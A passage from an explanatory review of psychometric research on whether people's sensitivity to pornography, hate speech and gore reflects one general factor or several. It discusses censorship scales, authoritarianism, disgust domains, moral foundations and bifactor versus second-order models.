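The sum of all 49 answers measures a person's overall willingness to censor. The seven answers about each kind of expression, such as pornography, are also added up to give a separate score for that kind. These seven scores are comparable because each covers the same media. If a person thinks the government should control television more tightly than newspapers, that opinion affects all seven scores alike.

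The scale also has features that favour a general factor. Every item is about government censorship, so someone who distrusts the government will give low answers throughout, even if hate speech and pornography disturb them to very different degrees. Opinions about particular media also add to the correlations between the scores. Both effects make differences between kinds of expression harder to detect. However, the scale covers only two of the four kinds of content, because it has no category for violence or shocking imagery.

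Lambe (2004), in *Who Wants to Censor Pornography and Hate Speech?*, compared the demographic, psychological and political characteristics associated with attitudes toward censoring pornography and toward censoring hate speech. Some characteristics related differently to the two attitudes, which fits the view that the two are separate. But as with the Florida survey, unequal loadings on a single factor could explain differences in the strength of these relationships, though not differences in their direction.

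### A trait that predicts opposite attitudes

Wentzel and Lambe (2025) found such a difference in a nationally representative sample of 2,850 American adults. The National Communication Association's *How authoritarianism and extraversion relate to censorship* (2025) summarizes the study. Wentzel and Lambe used the revised scale and measured two kinds of authoritarianism. Right-wing authoritarianism combines submission to established authorities, aggression that those authorities approve of, and strong attachment to convention. Left-wing authoritarianism is similarly aggressive but serves aims such as anti-racism or the redistribution of wealth. They expected people higher in either kind to be more willing to censor.

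| Willingness to censor | Right-wing authoritarians | Left-wing authoritarians |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | Higher | Higher |
| Defamation | Higher | Higher |
| Political speech | Higher | Higher |
| Hate speech | Lower | Higher |
| Speech about abortion | Lower | Higher |
| Speech that raises privacy issues | Lower | Higher |
| Commercial speech | No link reported | Higher |
| All kinds together | Lower | Higher |

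The more right-wing authoritarian people were, the more they wanted to censor pornography and the less they wanted to censor hate speech. To see why one factor can't account for this, take the one-factor model and add an outside trait, Z, which is related to people's answers only through their general sensitivity, G. With all scores standardized, the correlation between the trait and the score for any kind of expression i is:

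r(Z, xᵢ) = λᵢ × r(Z, G)

A general sensitivity makes people more willing to censor every kind of expression, so every loading λᵢ is positive. All the correlations must then have the same sign as r(Z, G). If right-wing authoritarians had slightly less general sensitivity than other people, they would be less willing to censor both hate speech and pornography. Unequal loadings can make one correlation much smaller than another, but they can't give the two opposite signs.

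Right-wing authoritarianism must therefore also be related to something specific to particular kinds of expression. The reversal is evidence that part of the one-factor model's leftover term, eᵢ, is a real attitude that a known trait can predict. If so, at least some of the differences between people like Ines and Karl are not due to chance.

The argument is compatible with a large general factor alongside the specific ones. Suppose that attitudes to pornography and hate speech correlate at 0.6, as in pattern A, and that right-wing authoritarianism is unrelated to general sensitivity. If authoritarianism correlates at 0.3 with the part specific to pornography and at −0.3 with the part specific to hate speech, its correlations with the two scores will be about 0.19 and −0.19. These correlations have opposite signs even though general sensitivity accounts for most of the variation in both scores.

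How separate the two attitudes are depends on the size of the correlations. If a trait correlates at a with one attitude and at −a with another, the two attitudes can't correlate more strongly than 1 − 2a². Correlations of 0.1 and −0.1 would therefore allow the attitudes to correlate at up to 0.98, and correlations of 0.3 and −0.3 would allow up to 0.82. The National Communication Association's summary gives only the direction of each link, and in a sample of 2,850 people, correlations as small as 0.03 can pass the kind of test that Wentzel and Lambe used. So the result counts strongly against a single factor but shows very little about how separate the two attitudes are.

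A total score can be misleading. Right-wing authoritarians were less willing to censor overall because the negative links outweighed the positive ones. Anyone who saw only the total would conclude that they are unusually tolerant and would get their attitude to pornography wrong.

#### Sensitivity or political loyalty?

The reversal may have more to do with politics than with sensitivity to kinds of content. People high in right-wing authoritarianism tend to be more hostile to marginalized groups, which hate speech often targets. Someone may want to protect hate speech because they share the opinions it expresses, or because they suspect the government would apply a ban mainly to their own side. If people thought of protests outside clinics when they read about speech on abortion, the same motives could explain that result too.

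There is separate evidence that politics affects attitudes to hate speech. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed people in ten countries a hateful post modelled on an example from X's guidelines. Ideology and free speech values both predicted what people wanted the platform to do about it. Among the 56 men in Downs's study of 155 students, political orientation was the only characteristic that predicted how harmful they considered hate speech. Authoritarianism did not, though it predicted how important they considered free speech. With so few men, a correlation had to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant, so Downs could easily have missed a weaker one.

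If the explanation is political, the factors would still be separate, but their meaning would change. Attitudes to hate speech would be distinct from attitudes to pornography because they depend more on which groups a person sides with. A survey that asks how offended people feel, not whether they support a law, might then find a weaker reversal or none.

Earlier studies also disagree about whether authoritarians are more likely to favour censoring hate speech. In 1994, Suedfeld and colleagues found that authoritarian students in Canada were more willing to censor racist, sexist and violent material. Andrade, in a master's thesis based on an online study of 293 people, found that right-wing authoritarians were no more likely than others to want online hate speech prohibited. Most researchers would have expected authoritarians to favour censorship of every kind, and Hadarics (2025), in *Democratic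 Backsliding Based on Illusions*, describes the link between authoritarianism and attitudes to free speech as consistent.

Different studies have found a positive link, no link and a negative link. This may be partly because the Canadian questionnaire combined racism with depictions of sexual violence. If authoritarian students objected mainly to the sexual material, their total score would be high even if racist material didn't bother them much. The studies also differ in country, decade and sample. None of this undermines the argument from the reversal, which compares the same people's answers to two sets of questions in a single survey. But the negative link with hate speech may not hold for authoritarians in general.

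### The case for something shared

The other column of the table offers some evidence for a general sensitivity. Left-wing authoritarians were more willing to censor all seven kinds of expression, including pornography and commercial speech, which are not obvious left-wing targets. If the seven attitudes were entirely separate, it would be odd for one trait to predict them all in the same direction.

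The matching signs do make a general factor more plausible, but they are weaker evidence for one than the reversal is against it. Opposite signs are impossible under a single factor, whereas matching signs can occur without one. For example, a trait can correlate at 0.3 with each of seven attitudes that are unrelated to each other, provided it has a separate connection with each.

The result may also come from how left-wing authoritarianism is measured. The best-known recent measure, from *Clarifying the Structure and Nature of Left-Wing Authoritarianism* (Costello and colleagues, 2021), has three parts, one of which is called "top-down censorship". High scorers on this part claim, for example, a right to be shielded from views that offend them, according to the P2P Foundation's *Left-Wing Authoritarianism Index*. Psychologists also long doubted that the trait existed. Bob Altemeyer, who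 pioneered research on right-wing authoritarianism, wrote in 1996 that he had probably found no authoritarians on the left (quoted in Young, *Left-wing authoritarianism is real and needs to be taken seriously*, 2021).

If Wentzel and Lambe used this index or a similar one, they were partly using one measure of support for censorship to predict another. The positive links would still suggest that people who favour censorship in general also favour it for each kind of expression, but would not show that a personality trait lies behind both. Researchers could test this by leaving out the censorship questions and checking whether the rest of the index still predicts all seven scores.

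The results for extraversion are better evidence for something shared, since an extraversion scale has no questions about censorship. Extraverts were less willing to censor five of the seven kinds of expression, all except pornography and political speech. When Wentzel and Lambe held right-wing authoritarianism constant, extraverts were less willing to censor those two as well. This would happen if extraverts scored slightly higher on right-wing authoritarianism, because people who score higher on it are more willing to censor pornography and political speech, which would hide the opposite effect of extraversion. Wentzel and Lambe warn that the result could be an error, partly because their extraversion scale was short.

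The three traits fit a mix of general and separate sensitivities better than they fit either a single factor or completely separate sensitivities. Left-wing authoritarianism and extraversion predict willingness to censor fairly consistently across types of content, while the effect of right-wing authoritarianism depends on the content. A single factor would make the three sets of correlations proportional to one another, because the same loadings would determine each set. The consistency of the first two traits would be a coincidence if the sensitivities were completely separate.

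### Several kinds of tolerance for speech

The separate factors need not match the usual categories of content. In *Psychological pillars of support for free speech*, Zakharin and Bates (2024) proposed that support for free speech has four correlated dimensions: tolerance of offensive speech, of disagreement, of heterodox speech (opinions that contradict accepted views) and of socially divisive speech. This model fitted the answers of 809 people well, and also those of a new sample of 721. In a third study, people's scores were reliable over seven months.

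This replication is stronger evidence than anything in the Florida survey or in the research on the Words Can Harm Scale, which tested the scale's structure twice on the same people. It shows that even tolerance of speech has more than one dimension, so a person may be happy to hear unpopular scientific theories and still want to silence crude insults.

Zakharin and Bates's work gives less support to the idea that sex, violence and hate each have their own sensitivity, because they divided speech by what might make it objectionable, and several of their categories can apply to the same content. A racist joke may be offensive and socially divisive, while a pornographic film may be offensive without being divisive. If people's attitudes follow these categories, their reactions to the offensiveness of the joke and the film could depend on one shared tolerance, and their reactions to the joke's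 divisiveness on another.

The scales may also measure a commitment to liberty more than a lack of sensitivity. Scores on a standard questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity accounted for less than 3% of the variation in support for free speech, a correlation of at most about 0.17. Zakharin and Bates suggest that liberty may be a separate moral concern.

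## Disgust and moral foundations as sources of separate sensitivities

People's sensitivities to different kinds of content might be separate because they come from different emotions or moral concerns. For example, Ines might be unable to look at an open wound because she is strongly averse to anything that could infect her, while Karl might switch off sex scenes because of how he feels about sex. We would then have little reason to expect one person to have both reactions. Psychologists have tested this idea mainly in research on moral values and on disgust, the emotion closest to most reactions to gore and shocking imagery.

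### Three kinds of disgust

*Microbes, Mating, and Morality* (Tybur, Lieberman and Griskevicius, 2009) argues that disgust evolved to solve three problems. Pathogen disgust keeps people away from sources of infection, such as corpses, rotten food and bodily fluids. Sexual disgust steers them away from partners and sexual acts that would have lowered their chances of raising healthy children. Moral disgust makes them avoid people who lie, cheat or steal. These problems call for different behaviour. For example, it makes sense to avoid all contact with an infectious person, but only sexual contact with a brother or sister.

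To test the theory, the researchers asked 14 people to list things they found disgusting, then had 160 students rate 58 of these from 0 to 6. They dropped ten items with very lopsided answers, including those about incest, which disgusted nearly everyone. Parallel analysis of the remaining items gave three factors, which matched the theory. In a second sample of 300 students, parallel analysis allowed a fourth factor, but its items differed from those in the fourth factor they had tried in the first sample, so they kept three. The final questionnaire, the Three Domain Disgust Scale, has seven items for each kind of disgust.

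| Kind of disgust | Sample items, with loadings |
|---|---|
| Pathogen | Standing near someone with body odour (0.74), touching a bloody cut by accident (0.66), seeing mould on leftovers (0.64) |
| Sexual | Taking someone you have just met home for sex (0.80), watching a pornographic video (0.79), hearing strangers have sex (0.66) |
| Moral | Forging a signature (0.75), stealing from a neighbour (0.69), deceiving a friend (0.58) |

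Among 507 students, sexual disgust correlated at 0.38 with pathogen disgust and 0.39 with moral disgust, while pathogen and moral disgust correlated at only 0.17. A model that separates the factors from noise in the answers gave almost the same correlations (0.40, 0.36 and 0.20), so noise does not explain why they are low. The 0.40 correlation between pathogen and sexual disgust implies, by Sheppard's theorem, that about 37% of people are above the median on one and below it on the other, compared with the 30% implied by Zhang's correlation between felt offence at pornography and at media violence.

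A single factor fits these answers very badly. Tybur and colleagues gave a 27-item version to 1,118 adults from every American state, and the one-factor model had a CFI of 0.49 and an RMSEA of 0.130. The three-factor model was much better (0.86 and 0.068), though its CFI still fell short of the usual cut-off. The three kinds of disgust also correlate with different traits, as the results from the 300 students show:

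| Trait | Pathogen | Sexual | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic tendencies | −0.02 | −0.25 | −0.38 |
| Feeling vulnerable to disease | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Neuroticism | 0.15 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

The rows are clearly not proportional to one another, as they would be if all three depended on one general factor. Psychopathic tendencies are most strongly related to moral disgust, while feeling vulnerable to disease is hardly related to moral disgust.

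A Chinese study, *Moral and Sexual Disgust Suppress Sexual Risk Behaviors* (Zhang, Zheng and Zheng, 2017), surveyed 584 men who have sex with men, after removing three sexual disgust items that didn't suit the sample. Men with more sexual disgust had fewer partners (a correlation of −0.20), while those with more pathogen disgust had slightly more (0.10). A single factor can't produce correlations with opposite signs, though both are small.

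The case for separate kinds of disgust doesn't depend on the evolutionary explanation. Tybur and colleagues predicted that women would exceed men most in sexual disgust, because a poor choice of partner has worse biological consequences for women. The prediction held in all four of their samples, and in the last the gap was 1.51 standard deviations for sexual disgust and 0.15 for pathogen disgust. But upbringing or experience of harassment could produce the same gap, and the item with the largest difference was about a stranger deliberately rubbing one's thigh in a lift.

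Researchers also dispute whether moral disgust is really disgust. Sceptics argue that people call a swindler disgusting only for emphasis. Tybur and colleagues reply that brain scans show overlapping activity when people consider infection, incest and dishonesty. The overlap is weak evidence, because regions such as the amygdala are active in other emotions too.

The scale's implications for harmful content are less clear. The item on pornography is one of the best measures of sexual disgust, so sensitivity to sexual material probably has its own source. None of the 21 items is about violence or hate speech, and the moral items are about dishonesty. The closest item to gore is the one about a bloody cut. An item dropped from the final version, about seeing a bone stick out of someone's leg, loaded on pathogen disgust at 0.45 and 0.53 in the two student samples. Reactions to gore therefore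 seem to be at least partly pathogen disgust, but Tybur and colleagues accept that corpses and gore are also "creepy and uncanny", which may be a separate reaction.

### Why researchers count different numbers of factors

Before 2009 most researchers used the Disgust Scale, which Haidt, McCauley and Rozin published in 1994. It rests on a different theory, in which some disgust protects the body and some protects people from reminders that they are mortal animals. Its 32 items cover food, animals, body products, corpses, injuries, hygiene, sex and magical contamination (such as chocolate shaped like dog faeces). Alpha was 0.81 for the total score but between 0.34 and 0.60 for the eight categories, so Haidt, McCauley and Rozin recommended using the total as a measure of general disgust.

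The Disgust Scale's total score looks unified partly because Haidt, McCauley and Rozin dropped their items on moral offences when the answers did not correlate with the rest. In 2007 Olatunji and colleagues removed seven more items for similar reasons, including all four about sex. The remaining 25 formed three strongly correlated factors: core disgust (spoiled milk, maggots), animal-reminder disgust (exposed intestines, a dead pet) and contamination disgust (drinking from someone else's glass). Dropping items that don't fit is a sensible way to build a consistent scale, but a scale built that way cannot show whether disgust is one thing.

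Tybur and colleagues conclude that the revised scale measures mostly pathogen disgust, which correlated at 0.92 with the scale's core factor. They also found that a model in which the scale's three factors correlate perfectly fitted just as well as one in which they don't, which is hard to reconcile with their own estimates of 0.60 to 0.79 for those correlations. The original scale seems to measure something broader. In *On the Origin of Shame*, Terrizzi and Shook (2020) found that among 195 American students it correlated almost as strongly with sexual disgust (0.62) as with pathogen disgust (0.65). Only four of its 32 items are about sex, so they are unlikely to account for all of its correlation with sexual disgust.

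The German version had five factors in its developers' sample of 220 people, but Petrowski and colleagues settled on three in their survey of 2,473, matching Olatunji's revision. The factor closest to gore has items about touching a corpse, pressing on a heavily bleeding wound and touching the stump of an amputated limb. It correlated at 0.71 with core disgust, the lowest of the three correlations between factors. Reactions to death and injury are therefore somewhat distinct even from reactions to other physically revolting things.

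The evidence for three factors over five is weak. The two models had almost the same CFI (0.82 and 0.829), and the five-factor model had the better (lower) RMSEA. Petrowski and colleagues preferred three factors because of the AIC (Akaike information criterion), where lower is also better. The AIC for five factors was nearly double that for three. Since the AIC grows with the number of people analysed, they probably fitted the five-factor model to about twice as many people, which would make the comparison meaningless.

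The method of analysis also affects how separate the factors look. Exploratory analysis lets each item have a small loading on every factor, whereas Petrowski and colleagues' confirmatory model allowed each item only one loading, so any other similarity between items on different factors had to be treated as correlation between the factors. In the German survey, the factors correlated at 0.60, 0.71 and 0.76 in the exploratory half of the sample and at 0.71, 0.80 and 0.88 in the confirmatory half. The sample was split at random, so the difference is almost certainly due to the method. A reader who compares an exploratory estimate from one study with a confirmatory estimate from another could easily mistake this effect for a difference between populations.

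### Being disgusted easily and minding it a lot

Most of these questionnaires ask how disgusting something is. Someone might give a high rating because disgust comes easily to them or because they find the feeling very hard to bear. Psychologists call the first trait disgust propensity and the second disgust sensitivity. (Sensitivity to harmful content, in the sense of how readily it disturbs a person, is closer to disgust propensity.)

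In *Factor Structure, Reliability, and Validity*, Iwasa, Tanaka and Yamada (2016) used a Japanese version of the Disgust Propensity and Sensitivity Scale to measure both traits in 973 adults, most of them about 20 years old. One propensity item is "I become disgusted more easily than other people", and one sensitivity item is "It scares me when I feel nauseous". The two factors correlated at 0.67, and a two-factor model fitted better than a one-factor model (CFI 0.92 against 0.85).

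Disgust propensity and disgust sensitivity also correlated differently with anxiety. With the other trait held constant, sensitivity better predicted fear of one's own anxiety symptoms (a weight of 0.55, against 0.16 for propensity), while propensity better predicted being anxious in general (0.39, against 0.19 for sensitivity). But the two predicted obsessive-compulsive symptoms about equally well, and Iwasa and colleagues say it is still unclear how distinct they are.

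The distinction matters for content controls because people with similar ratings may need different settings. Someone who is easily disgusted but soon gets over it may want fewer mildly unpleasant pictures in their feed, while a person who is seldom disgusted but dreads the feeling may be happy with an ordinary feed as long as a filter reliably catches the worst images.

The distinction between disgust propensity (how easily people become disgusted) and disgust sensitivity (how much they mind being disgusted) may matter for the number of dimensions. In Terrizzi and Shook's sample of 195 students at one university, 71% of them women, propensity correlated at 0.34 with pathogen disgust but only 0.13 with sexual disgust, while sensitivity correlated at 0.39 with both. Sensitivity may therefore be more general than propensity, though results from one such sample are only a hint.

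### The appetite for gore

Many people seek out the material that others want to avoid. Scrivner (2021), in *The psychology of morbid curiosity*, developed a 24-item scale to measure how much people want to learn about dangerous things. It has four factors:

- **Minds of dangerous people**, such as watching an interview with a serial killer
- **Paranormal danger**, such as attending an exorcism
- **Interpersonal violence**, such as watching gladiators fight
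- **Body violation**, such as seeing an autopsy

The four factors correlated at 0.40 to 0.47 in an exploratory analysis and at 0.71 to 0.88 in a confirmatory one. The German disgust survey showed the same pattern, although here the samples also differed. In South Korea, Byeon and Song (변 and 송, 2024) found that five factors fitted a shortened version better, with sorcery as a separate factor. Their exploratory sample had only 145 people.

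Scores on the scale predict what people choose to look at. Scrivner gave 137 people 32 choices between something morbid and something similar but harmless, such as an interview with an FBI profiler or one with an astronaut. Their scores accounted for 53% of the variation in how many morbid options they picked. But they had filled in the questionnaire just beforehand, so some may have tried to match their choices to their answers.

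Morbid curiosity has only a weak negative correlation with disgust, which suggests that seeking out such material is not simply the opposite of being sensitive to it. Among 329 adults, the correlation with the revised Disgust Scale was −0.19, so each accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other. At that correlation, about 22% of people are above the median on both, compared with 25% if the two were unrelated. Curiosity about body violation and animal-reminder disgust, which are closer in content, had only a slightly stronger correlation (−0.22). Curiosity had almost no relation to contamination disgust (−0.03), so someone who avoids public toilets out of disgust may be as interested as anyone else in watching an autopsy.

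Disgust is only one way of being disturbed, and fear may matter more. Morbid curiosity correlated at 0.50 with fearlessness, but at only −0.04 with a broader measure of emotionality. Whichever measure is the better comparison, curiosity about disturbing content and aversion to it look like two traits, and a person can be high in both. Watching a lot of true crime on a streaming service shows that someone is curious about murder, but gives little indication of whether they want to see the bodies.

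### Moral foundations

Disgust offers no obvious explanation for objections to hate speech. Moral foundations theory might, because it traces moral judgement to several separate concerns. The original version has five: care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. According to *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (2026), the theory holds that each evolved in response to a recurrent social problem, and that cultures differ in how much weight they give to each. (The theory of dyadic morality, by contrast, reduces all of them to perceived harm.)

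Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) revised moral foundations theory in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, using data from 25 populations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They split fairness into equality, which is about equal treatment and outcomes, and proportionality, which is about people getting what they deserve. Their questionnaire, the MFQ-2, covers the six resulting foundations. People rate how well each of its 36 statements describes them or their opinions.

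On this theory, objections to violence should come mainly from care, because its victims suffer. Objections to sexual material should come mainly from purity, and people who value purity do tend to condemn pornography and casual sex, whatever their politics. Hate speech can violate both care, because it hurts the people it targets, and equality, because it treats them as inferior. Purity might also explain some reactions to shocking imagery.

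The theory may also explain why right-wing authoritarians in Wentzel and Lambe's survey were more willing to censor pornography but less willing to censor hate speech. Care and fairness are usually correlated, and psychologists call them the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are also correlated, and psychologists call them the binding foundations because they hold groups together. Liberals rely mostly on the individualizing foundations, while conservatives also give weight to the binding ones. People who care a lot about authority and purity but relatively little about equality would have a reason to restrict pornography and less reason to restrict hate speech.

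Critics often argue that, because the foundations within these groups are correlated, they overlap too much to count as separate. Some researchers combine them. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions on intergroup dishonesty*, for example, averages loyalty, authority and purity into a single score. If purity is mostly part of a general traditionalism, a purity-based sensitivity to sexual content may be hard to tell apart from conservatism.

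Unreliable measurement makes the overlap between foundations hard to judge. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* reports alphas of only 0.61 for care and 0.56 for fairness on a Polish version of the first questionnaire. If those alphas are accurate, care and fairness scores would correlate at only about 0.58 (the square root of 0.61 × 0.56) even if the two foundations were identical. A moderate correlation between the scores therefore doesn't show that the foundations are distinct.

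Critics also say the structure is unstable. In a study of 27 countries, the statistical procedure could not find a solution for the five-factor model, according to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026). But *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reached the opposite conclusion using a short version of the questionnaire in 30 societies.

The MFQ-2 is the main response to these criticisms. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2* (2025) reports that the MFQ-2's six-factor model fits very well, with a CFI of 0.979 and an RMSEA of 0.024. Those figures come from the team that designed the questionnaire, but they are far better than any for the disgust scales. They are stronger evidence against the criticism of poor fit than against the criticism of overlap, because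 a model can fit well even when its factors are strongly correlated.

A good fit also can't show that the foundations cause people's reactions to content. One purity item in the first questionnaire was the statement that people should not do disgusting things, even if no one is harmed. Easily disgusted people are likely to agree, so purity scores and dislike of gore or pornography may be linked partly because both reflect disgust.

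The disgust research also casts doubt on purity as a single source of sensitivity, because sexual and pathogen disgust correlate at only about 0.4. The correlation should be higher if purity explained reactions to both sexual and revolting content. Moral foundations may have little influence on what people want banned, since they only weakly predicted support for free speech in Zakharin and Bates's research.

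## The view that a general sensitivity sits above specific ones

Sexual and pathogen disgust correlate at about 0.4, and feeling offended by pornography correlates with feeling offended by media violence at 0.58. These correlations are too low for a single sensitivity and too high for unrelated ones. A compromise is that people differ both in how easily they are disturbed in general and in how much they mind each kind of content. Ines and Karl could then have the same general sensitivity, but Ines could mind gore more than that level would predict, and Karl could mind sex more than it would predict.

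Psychologists can model this idea with the general factor above the specific ones (a second-order model) or alongside them (a bifactor model).

### Above or alongside

In a second-order model, general sensitivity affects how much a person minds each kind of content, and that in turn affects their answers:

Fₖ = γₖG + uₖ

xᵢ = λᵢFₖ + eᵢ

As before, Fₖ is the person's sensitivity to content of kind k, G is their general sensitivity and λᵢ is the loading of question i. The new terms are γₖ, the loading of that kind of content on general sensitivity, and uₖ, the part of Fₖ that general sensitivity doesn't explain.

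Take a question about how disturbing a photograph of an open wound would be. Suppose that it has a loading of 0.8 on sensitivity to shocking imagery, which has a loading of 0.7 on general sensitivity. With everything standardized, the variance in the answers has three parts:

- general: (0.8 × 0.7)² = 0.31
- specific to shocking imagery: 0.8² × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.33
- error: 1 − 0.8² = 0.36

General sensitivity affects answers to questions about shocking imagery only through sensitivity to shocking imagery, so the ratio of the general part to the specific part must be the same for every such question. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) calls this a proportionality constraint.

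A bifactor model drops the restriction. Each answer depends directly on general sensitivity and on a specific factor, Sₖ, and the factors are usually uncorrelated:

xᵢ = aᵢG + bᵢSₖ + eᵢ

The two loadings, aᵢ and bᵢ, can take any values. Perhaps the wound mainly upsets squeamish people, while a news photograph of a dead child upsets anyone who is easily disturbed. A bifactor model can represent that difference, but a second-order model can't.

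| Invented question about shocking imagery | General | Specific | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order: open wound (λ = 0.8) | 31% | 33% | 36% |
| Second-order: a vaguer question (λ = 0.5) | 12% | 13% | 75% |
| Bifactor: open wound (a = 0.3, b = 0.7) | 9% | 49% | 42% |
| Bifactor: dead child in the news (a = 0.7, b = 0.3) | 49% | 9% | 42% |

In a bifactor model, the specific factor for shocking imagery is only the part of a person's sensitivity to such imagery that remains after removing general sensitivity. Someone who minds gore a great deal can therefore still score low on it if they mind everything else even more.

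### How much of a total score is general

Both models allow researchers to calculate omega hierarchical, the share of the variance in a total score that comes from the general factor. The Personality Project, a website about the statistics of personality research, attributes the measure to McDonald. The formula uses the loadings on the general factor:

ω_h = (sum of all the aᵢ)² / variance of the total score

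For a second-order model, aᵢ is λᵢ × γₖ.

Omega hierarchical shows much better than Cronbach's alpha whether a total score measures one thing. The imaginary survey described earlier had ten questions about gore and ten about sex, which correlated at 0.6 within each set and 0.1 between them. Its alpha was an excellent 0.91. If all twenty questions load equally on the general factor, each loading is √0.1, or about 0.32. The squared sum of the loadings is then 40 and the variance of the total score is 148, so omega hierarchical is 40/148, or 0.27. About 68% of the variance comes from the two specific sensitivities, and the remaining 5% is error.

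A high omega hierarchical doesn't show what the general factor is, since anything that affects all the answers counts towards it. In the earlier example of a habit of agreeing with statements, sensitivities to gore and sex were unrelated, and every question had a loading of 0.3 on the habit. Omega hierarchical would be 0.25, even though there was no general sensitivity.

### How widely people draw the concept of harm

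The best-developed second-order model on a related topic is in McGrath and Haslam (2020), *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*. Haslam argued in 2016 that concepts such as bullying and trauma have expanded over recent decades to include milder cases and new kinds of cases, because people have become more sensitive to harm. The scale measures how broadly each person defines these concepts.

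It consists of 40 short stories, ten each for bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. People rate from 1 to 6 how far they agree that each story is an example of its concept. For example, they rate how far they agree that it is trauma when a fifteen-year-old struggles to make friends after his family moves to another state, or that it is prejudice when a woman clutches her purse without realizing it as two African American men walk towards her.

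McGrath and Haslam tested the scale on two samples of American online workers and one of psychology students in Australia. In each study they fitted a second-order model with general concept breadth at the top.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 350 | 301 | 339 |
| Correlations between subscales | 0.29 to 0.47 | 0.32 to 0.50 | 0.23 to 0.47 |
| Loading of bullying on general breadth | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
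| Loading of prejudice | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Loading of trauma | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Loading of mental disorder | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| RMSEA | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| CFI | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

General breadth accounts for 55% of the differences in how broadly people define bullying and prejudice, 35% for trauma and only 21% for mental disorder, based on the squared loadings from Study 3. McGrath and Haslam don't report omega hierarchical, but their loadings and alphas imply a value of roughly 0.61 to 0.65. The total score therefore mostly reflects general breadth, though about a quarter of its variance comes from the particular concepts. The correlations between concepts range from 0.23 to 0.47, which by Sheppard's theorem means that 34% to 43% of people are still above the median on one concept in a pair and below it on the other.

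McGrath and Haslam call concept breadth a general phenomenon because it links concepts that have little else in common. The breadths of bullying and prejudice might correlate because both involve a perpetrator and a victim, but the breadth of bullying also correlates with that of mental disorder, which needs no perpetrator. To check whether some people have broad concepts of everything, they also asked questions such as whether chess is a sport. The number of yes answers correlated with harm concept breadth at 0.22 in Study 2 and −0.12 in Study 3. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, conclude that harm is what the four concepts have in common.

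#### A good RMSEA and a poor CFI

The model's fit weakens the claim. An RMSEA of 0.05 is good, but a CFI of 0.77 is far from adequate. The two measures give different results because the 40 stories are only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.14 in Study 3. Calculated from the published figures, the RMSEA would be only about 0.10 even for a model in which no two stories are related, so a value of 0.05 is weaker evidence of good fit than it appears.

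McGrath and Haslam reply that they didn't design the scale to maximize fit, and that a deliberately varied set of stories is unlikely to fit a simple model closely. That is reasonable, and the misfit may have little to do with the general factor. Based on their loadings and alphas, the bullying and prejudice subscales should correlate at 0.44, and the actual correlation was 0.47. The bullying and mental disorder subscales should correlate at 0.26, and the actual correlation was 0.23. The model therefore predicts fairly well for the two pairs whose correlations they report exactly. Much of the misfit probably comes from similarities between stories about the same concept that the model leaves out.

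A bigger problem is that the study doesn't report how well a one-factor model or a model with four correlated factors fits the same data. Without those comparisons, it can't show that a general factor above four specific ones describes people better than either alternative. The positive correlations are good evidence that something is shared, but they don't establish which of the three structures is right.

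#### Breadth of concepts is not tolerance of content

Concept breadth is related to sensitivity to harmful content but distinct from it. A trauma therapist may have a very broad concept of trauma and still listen to disturbing stories all day, while someone who thinks only soldiers can be traumatized may be unable to watch a war film. McGrath and Haslam distinguish concept breadth, which concerns the meaning of words, from emotional reactions to suffering. Concept breadth correlated at only 0.21 with empathic concern and 0.20 with a tendency to negative emotions.

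The scale also omits most of the relevant content. Its stories about prejudice come closest to hate speech, but it has no subscale for sexual material or gore. In Study 2, the breadth of people's harm concepts correlated at 0.44 with concern about harm as a moral foundation and at −0.03 with concern about purity. People who value purity tend to condemn pornography, so there is little reason to expect people with broad concepts of harm to mind it more than others do. The scale's general factor may therefore cover only concepts that involve psychological harm, much as the Words Can Harm Scale covers only words.

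### A bifactor model of violent pornography

In *Pornography Violence Exposure Scale*, Estévez-García, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues (2026) fitted a bifactor model to data more closely related to harmful content. They asked 2,181 Spanish adults aged 18 to 35 who had watched pornography in the past year how often they saw each of ten kinds of content while watching it. The ten kinds fell into three levels: non-violent scenes, coercion, and physical aggression.

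Omega hierarchical was 0.84, so a total score would mostly reflect general exposure. The reliabilities of the three specific factors were only 0.34, 0.19 and 0.11. If a survey of sensitivity gave the same result, separate scores for each kind of content would add very little information beyond the total score.

The evidence for the bifactor model itself is weaker. In its original form, it had a worse RMSEA than the model with three correlated factors (0.087 against 0.080). It fit better on most measures after the researchers added two correlations between particular kinds of scene, chosen by looking for the largest misfits. They added only one such correlation to the three-factor model. A check on two halves of the sample reduces the risk of fitting noise, but the comparison is still uneven.

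The study also measured what people see, but this is a poor guide to their sensitivity because someone may often come across violent scenes and still hate them.

### Why bifactor models win too easily

The main objection to bifactor models is that they tend to fit better than competing models even when they are wrong. Most of the evidence comes from research on intelligence and mental illness, where researchers have long used general factors.

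Cucina and Byle (2017), in *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, compared the two models on intelligence tests taken by about 1.7 million people. The bifactor model fitted better in more than 90% of comparisons. They also describe a simulation by Morgan and colleagues, who generated data from a second-order model and then chose whichever model had the better CFI, RMSEA or similar measure of fit. This method selected the bifactor model between 64% and 83% of the time, even though the data came from the second-order model. Cucina and Byle argue that this bias is too small to explain a rate above 90%, so the bifactor model's advantage must be partly real.

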